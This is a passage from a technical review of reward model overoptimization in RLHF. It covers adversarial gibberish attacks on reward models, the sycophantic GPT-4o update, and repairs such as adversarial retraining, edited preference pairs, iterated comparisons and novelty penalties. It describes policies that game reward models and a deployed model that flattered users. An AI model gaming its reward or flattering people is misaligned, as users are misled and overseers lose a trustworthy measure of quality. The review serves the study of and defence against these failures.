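Testing whether the gibberish transfers between reward models would help show whether it exploits a pattern in the preference data or a defect of one model. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test. They trained a new attack against each reward model, which shows that both are vulnerable but not that they share a weakness. The two models belong to the same series but build on different language models, so using each to score the gibberish found by attacking the other would be informative and take little compute.

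The researchers cut off the gibberish from their first method at different points and scored what remained. The first 1,792 tokens scored about +7, and the full 2,048 scored over +30. If many weak cues simply added up, we would expect a steadier rise. The sudden jump is weak evidence of a defect in the reward model, though the last 256 tokens could also have contained the most effective cues.

Evidence from other attacks is mixed. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer from attacks on one reward model and none between two others, but they designed their search to favour weaknesses that reward models don't share. The attack in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* raised scores from all three judges tested, and human evaluators flagged its answers as suspicious almost as rarely as ordinary ones.

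The most likely explanation is that the readable attacks mostly use cues that many judges share, while the gibberish exploits defects. Preference data contain almost no gibberish, so a gibberish string as a whole can't have been a useful cue. But its fragments could still activate features that detect good answers in ordinary text, much as a faint texture can activate a network's features for "cat".

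### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

In May 2025, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

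A change of this kind needs no defect in either signal. Suppose the main signal takes away 1 point for flattery and the user ratings add 1.5. If the ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, flattery changes the total by

$$-(1 - w) + 1.5w = 2.5w - 1$$

Flattery lowers the policy's score by 0.25 points at a weight of 0.3 and raises it by 0.25 at a weight of 0.5. A moderate change in the mixture can therefore reverse what the policy learns.

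OpenAI's account supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The company called the account an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, or curves of reward and quality during training, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the new signal or whether less optimization would have prevented it.

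Before GPT-4o's new version was released, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried it in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. If users preferred the flattering responses, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would also have rewarded flattery. Flattery in GPT-4o is therefore a better example of a cue that raters reward than of one that stopped predicting their preferences.

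### The search for a fixed-shift test on preferences

None of these studies shows whether optimized responses contain hidden information about what people prefer. A preference version of the fixed-shift experiment could test this by training a new reward model only on pairs in which a worse response wins because of changes readers can't notice. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

Several studies include part of this experiment. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) changes responses, while trying to preserve their meaning, until a reward model reverses a correct preference. The resulting pairs are close to those the experiment would need, but the study uses them to test existing reward models.

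Bukharin and colleagues train new reward models on responses that exploit a reward model, but they label those responses as rejected. This teaches the new model to avoid the exploit, whereas a fixed-shift test requires labeling those responses as preferred.

Baldo and colleagues probably come closest. They retrained their reward model on about 30,000 ordinary pairs plus about 15,000 based on exploits they had discovered. Its test accuracy stayed about the same, and a policy trained against it still exploited it, mostly through different behaviours. This suggests that the old exploits weren't essential to the model's accuracy. But the new model could have learned everything it needed for the test from the ordinary pairs, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from the exploit-based pairs alone.

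A preference version would also be harder to interpret than the image version. With ten image classes, researchers could count how often a network gave the correct label, the shifted label or one of the other eight. A comparison between two responses has only two possible outcomes. If the new reward model learned some hidden information and also learned to prefer visibly worse answers, the two effects could cancel out and leave its accuracy near 50%, as if it had learned nothing.

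A version with random labels would avoid this. Researchers would pick the winner of each pair by a coin toss, then change the winner until the original reward model preferred it. Visible quality would then be unrelated to the label, so accuracy above 50% on ordinary pairs would have to come from the changes. Some of those changes might be faint traces of things that readers can notice, as in the random-label images, so researchers would need both versions. A gold model could label the ordinary test pairs cheaply, but only human readers could confirm that people can't see the changes.

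## Attempts to train reward models that are harder to push

Attempts to fix reward models give indirect evidence about what policies exploit. If researchers remove a suspected cause of exploitation and the quality of the policy's outputs then holds up for longer under optimization, that cause probably contributed.

A repair's effect on ordinary accuracy is another clue to what it removed. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images by about eight points, as we would expect if the network had stopped using patterns that helped it classify them. A repair that doesn't lower accuracy more likely removed a defect, or a cue whose information the model could get elsewhere.

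### Training on responses that fool the model

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, starts with their attack, which trains a policy to write responses that the attacked reward model scores highly and a second one scores badly. They keep the responses that the attacked model scores above the starting policy's average and for which the two models' scores are unusually far apart. Each becomes the loser in a new training pair, with an ordinary response as the winner. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again.

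The method needs no new human labels because it assumes that a response causing so much disagreement is bad. To check how well the attack worked on three leading reward models, four people compared pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced them. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred one response and the people preferred the other.

| Reward model | Example of what it overrated | Success of the attack | Success of ordinary overoptimization |
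|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish inside a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | Missing punctuation | 79% | 18% |

A 405-billion-parameter language model used as the judge rated only 24% of the attacks on the Llama-Nemotron model as successful. Bukharin and colleagues warn that such judges may be misled by the same responses.

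They then trained policies against repaired reward models with ordinary reinforcement learning. With real preference data, the policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In a simulation with a gold model, peak quality rose only slightly, so the repair mainly delayed the decline.

The particular responses that the attack found seem to have mattered, not just the addition of bad responses to the training data. A rival method called RRM provides a rough control, since it adds pairs in which one response comes from a different prompt. RRM also worked well, but Bukharin and colleagues found training with Adv-RM much more stable.

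The repair didn't reduce ordinary accuracy. The overall score on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, although it fell about one point on easy chat questions and rose about three on hard ones. The main drawback was that the whole process took 672 hours on A100 processors, up from 224.

Since the attack looks for errors that a second reward model doesn't make, I read the delay as evidence that defects specific to individual models cause part of the early failure. The unchanged accuracy fits this reading. But training on the new pairs may also have had a more general effect, such as making the reward model score odd text lower. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policies worse, and Bukharin and colleagues think this is because the attacks weren't very varied.

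The reliance on disagreement also leaves a large gap, because the method can miss responses that every reward model overrates, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The attacking policy maximizes the first model's score minus $\lambda$ times the second's, and the researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, an odd phrase that adds 2 points to the first score alone raises the attacker's reward by 2. A confident tone that adds 1.5 points to both scores changes the reward by $1.5 - 15 = -13.5$. The attacker therefore learns to avoid a confident tone, and retraining includes no examples in which that tone loses. Retraining could even strengthen the reward model's preference for a confident tone, if the losing responses sound less confident than the winners.

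### Editing pairs so that only quality differs

Researchers can target a shared cue, such as a confident tone, by changing the training pairs. Suppose a reward model computes the score $aq + bt$, where $q$ is the quality of a response and $t$ is 1 if it sounds confident and 0 if it doesn't. The Bradley-Terry probability that one response beats another depends only on $a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta t$, where $\Delta q$ and $\Delta t$ are the differences in quality and tone. If an edit makes the two responses equally confident, $\Delta t$ is zero, so training on that pair raises $a$, the weight on quality, but doesn't change $b$.

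Pairs that differ only in quality therefore teach the model what to reward, but they don't make it unlearn the tone. Unlearning it also requires pairs that differ in tone but not in quality, with each tone winning half the time. The average loss on such pairs is 0.95 when $b$ is 1.5 and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when $b$ is zero, so gradient descent removes the model's reliance on tone.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes Crome, a method that uses a causal model to alter existing training data and trains the reward model on the results. Its evaluation includes a reproduction of reWordBench. That benchmark suits a method meant to remove surface cues, but it applies fixed changes and doesn't search for new weaknesses.

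RRM's mismatched pairs similarly train the model to prefer a plain answer to the right question over a polished, confident answer to the wrong one, so style stops predicting the winner. But these pairs may become too easy. If being on topic adds 8 points to the reward and a confident tone adds 1.5, the plain answer wins by 6.5 points and the loss is only 0.0015. Training then barely lowers the weight on tone, which can still decide between two answers that are both on topic.

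Editing preference pairs seems to reduce a reward model's accuracy less than deleting unbalanced ones. Accuracy on WebGPT fell sharply when Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs to remove the advantage of longer answers. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited pairs to counter jargon and other cues, the RewardBench score barely changed. But jargon was only a weak predictor of people's choices, so a model could stop rewarding it without losing much accuracy. Using edited pairs to counter a stronger predictor might reduce accuracy more.

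All of these methods depend on the edits changing only the intended feature. If a language model adds useful detail whenever it makes an answer sound confident, labelling the two versions as a tie teaches the reward model to ignore useful detail as well.

### Collecting new comparisons

Developers can ask people to compare a policy's responses as its training progresses, instead of predicting what it will exploit. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of people, compared the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on the comparisons and a policy against that reward model.

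Fresh comparisons helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. In one version, the reward model trained only on the newest comparisons, so it had no more data in the fourth round than in the first, yet it did much better. The first-round policies' gold scores fell below zero once their divergence from the starting policy passed about 200, while the fourth-round policies' scores stayed positive. Some of the original failure must therefore have come from a lack of comparisons between responses like those an optimized policy writes.

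Training on the comparisons from all four rounds worked best. Some of the extra gain may come simply from having four times as much data, and training on all the data so far takes more compute each round. Averaging the scores of the reward models from different rounds wasn't much better than using the latest model alone, at least with the smallest reward models.

Gains slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. The slowdown roughly fits a formula that Gao and colleagues proposed but did not test, in which $k$ rounds add an amount proportional to $\ln k$. Under this formula, the second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41, and the fourth 0.29. The match is loose because the formula describes one run divided into rounds, while the most successful policies here started afresh each round.

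That fresh start mattered because improving the reward model doesn't necessarily fix a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's responses had become less varied, so it may rarely have written anything better for the improved reward model to reinforce. Starting each round from a blend of the old and new policies helped on average, but it didn't fix the most over-optimized runs.

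The study provides less evidence about which kind of error caused the failures, because new comparisons can correct an exaggerated cue as well as a defect. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, the results also leave out cues that human raters wrongly reward. Wolf and colleagues focus on how closely the reward model's scores match the gold model's during optimization, which doesn't show whether the reward model became better or worse on ordinary pairs.

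### Using the policy's internal states

People need time to compare responses, and the policy changes with every training step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, a method that continuously updates the reward model without new labels. A reward model normally condenses a response into a list of numbers and turns that list into a score. R2M mixes in information from the policy's last layer, taken as the policy processes the same response. The weight on this information grows during training to a maximum of 30% or 40%, depending on the policy.

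After each policy update, R2M also trains the reward model a little. In the dialogue experiments, it took eight responses to each prompt and trained the reward model to prefer the one with the highest score to the one with the lowest. An extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores. R2M updates only the final scoring layer and the part that reads the policy's states, so this training takes little compute.

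Ordinary accuracy improved. On 1,024 held-out pairs, the original reward model was right 72.3% of the time. R2M reached 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. The trained policies also did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses and the results take account of length:

| Training of the Llama policy | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 22.9% |
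| Fixed reward model | 28.4% |
| Updated scoring layer, without the policy's states | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise instead of the policy's states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

The policy's states therefore seem to contain useful information. Responses were also longer than before training but shorter than with the fixed reward model, so the policy may have relied less on length.

But these results don't show that R2M removes a false cue, and its labeling method gives some reason to doubt that it does. In the paper's example of rewarded apologies, the policy learned the cue and kept apologizing until training collapsed. Suppose an apologetic answer gets the highest score in its group, 2.5, and a better, plainer answer gets the lowest, 2.0. R2M then labels the apologetic answer as the winner and trains the reward model to prefer it even more.

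The policy's states might prevent this by changing the scores before R2M chooses the pair. The researchers sorted responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model. The policy's states had an average similarity of 0.75 within the normal group and 0.67 within the exploiting group, but 0.45 between the two. A reward model could use this difference to recognize exploitation, but it would still need some evidence about which group is worse. The paper illustrates the problem with the apologies, but it evaluates the repair by accuracy and win rates and doesn't test whether the updated model stops rewarding apologies.

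### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Another option is to leave the reward model alone and limit what the optimizer can select. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-$n$ selection. They train a small network $P$ to predict the reward model's internal description $T$ of typical responses from the language model. The predictions are usually worse for unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts the prediction error from the reward $\hat{r}$:

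$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat{r}(x,y) - \lambda \left\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\right\|^2$$

Versions of the network $P$ that predicted the descriptions more accurately were worse at selecting responses, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar descriptions well.

Yu and colleagues trained $P$ on answers to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder collections. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

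| Problems | Reward model alone, best $n$ | Reward model alone, $n = 512$ | Penalty alone, $n = 512$ | Both, $n = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the two harder collections, it worked better without the reward model. Adding the reward model's scores to the penalty halved accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard.

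Part of the benefit came from formatting. The instructions asked for the final number after a particular marker, but the reward model often scored long answers without the marker higher. In one example, it ranked a wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a correct, properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that most responses to easier problems contain the right answer, and that the penalty filters out the ones that don't follow the format. This improvement doesn't show that the penalty can detect faulty reasoning in a familiar format.

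The method doesn't change the reward model, so the model's accuracy on ordinary pairs stays the same. The penalty could, however, reject answers that are unusual because they are unusually good. This risk didn't outweigh the benefits on these problems, but it might matter more for creative writing or research.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified linear setting. In this setting, familiar responses vary only in certain directions. The reward model is exactly right about those directions but also gives some weight to other directions. If the mistaken part of the score varies as much as the correct part, plain best-of-$n$ gets $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of the best achievable quality. With a suitable penalty, that share approaches 100% as $n$ grows.

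The proof therefore assumes that the reward model makes no mistakes about familiar cues. It applies to accidental weights, such as the weight on a texture that is zero in every natural photograph, but not to predictive cues that a policy can push. A confident tone is familiar, so the penalty would barely affect it. Even without the penalty, quality in this setting keeps rising with $n$, so the theory doesn't explain the declines in the table either.

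### Attacks on repaired reward models

The best test of a repair is a new attack designed or trained after the repair is finished. Bukharin and colleagues did part of this by training a new attacking policy against the latest reward model in every round. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. But every attacker used the same search method, which misses errors that reward models share.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) points out that the repaired models were not tested against standard attacks. It adds that researchers often design defences around one type of attack and rarely test them against others, and it includes such tests in its own evaluation.

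An attack can also fail because its search method is weak. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked an unrepaired reward model in their simulation, the full method succeeded on 93% of prompts under their strict test. Giving the two reward models equal weight cut this to 16%, and removing the requirement for a high score cut it to zero, although the attacked model was just as vulnerable in all three cases. Similarly, some image networks looked robust under PGD but failed completely under AutoAttack.

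The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues would be a useful further test. It doesn't rely on disagreement between reward models, so it could find errors that several of them share. It also produces text that Adv-RM's attacker, which starts training as a chatbot, might rarely write.

Ordinary policy training is a weaker test, but it matters most in practice, and the results are fairly clear. Some overoptimization remained after Wolf and colleagues' four rounds, and the policy that Baldo and colleagues trained against their repaired reward model still exploited it, mostly in new ways. The old exploits were therefore part of the problem, but removing them didn't stop the exploitation.

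Success against known exploits can't rule out unknown ones, however many prompts researchers test. If an attack fails on 128 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it would work on no more than about 2.3% of similar prompts, but that limit applies only to the attack tested. Yu and colleagues point out that people can easily collect examples of good responses for training but can't list every way to exploit a reward model. Retraining can also create new defects, because a model trained from scratch may accidentally give weight to patterns that its predecessor ignored.

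A defence that works against known attacks can still fail against a new one, as the Go program KataGo shows. After nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo with a modest amount of search lost most of its games to a new adversary trained with a small fraction of the defender's training computation. A comparable test for reward models would give a new attacker unrestricted access to the repaired model and a similar fraction of the defender's computation, then have people judge the responses the attacker finds.
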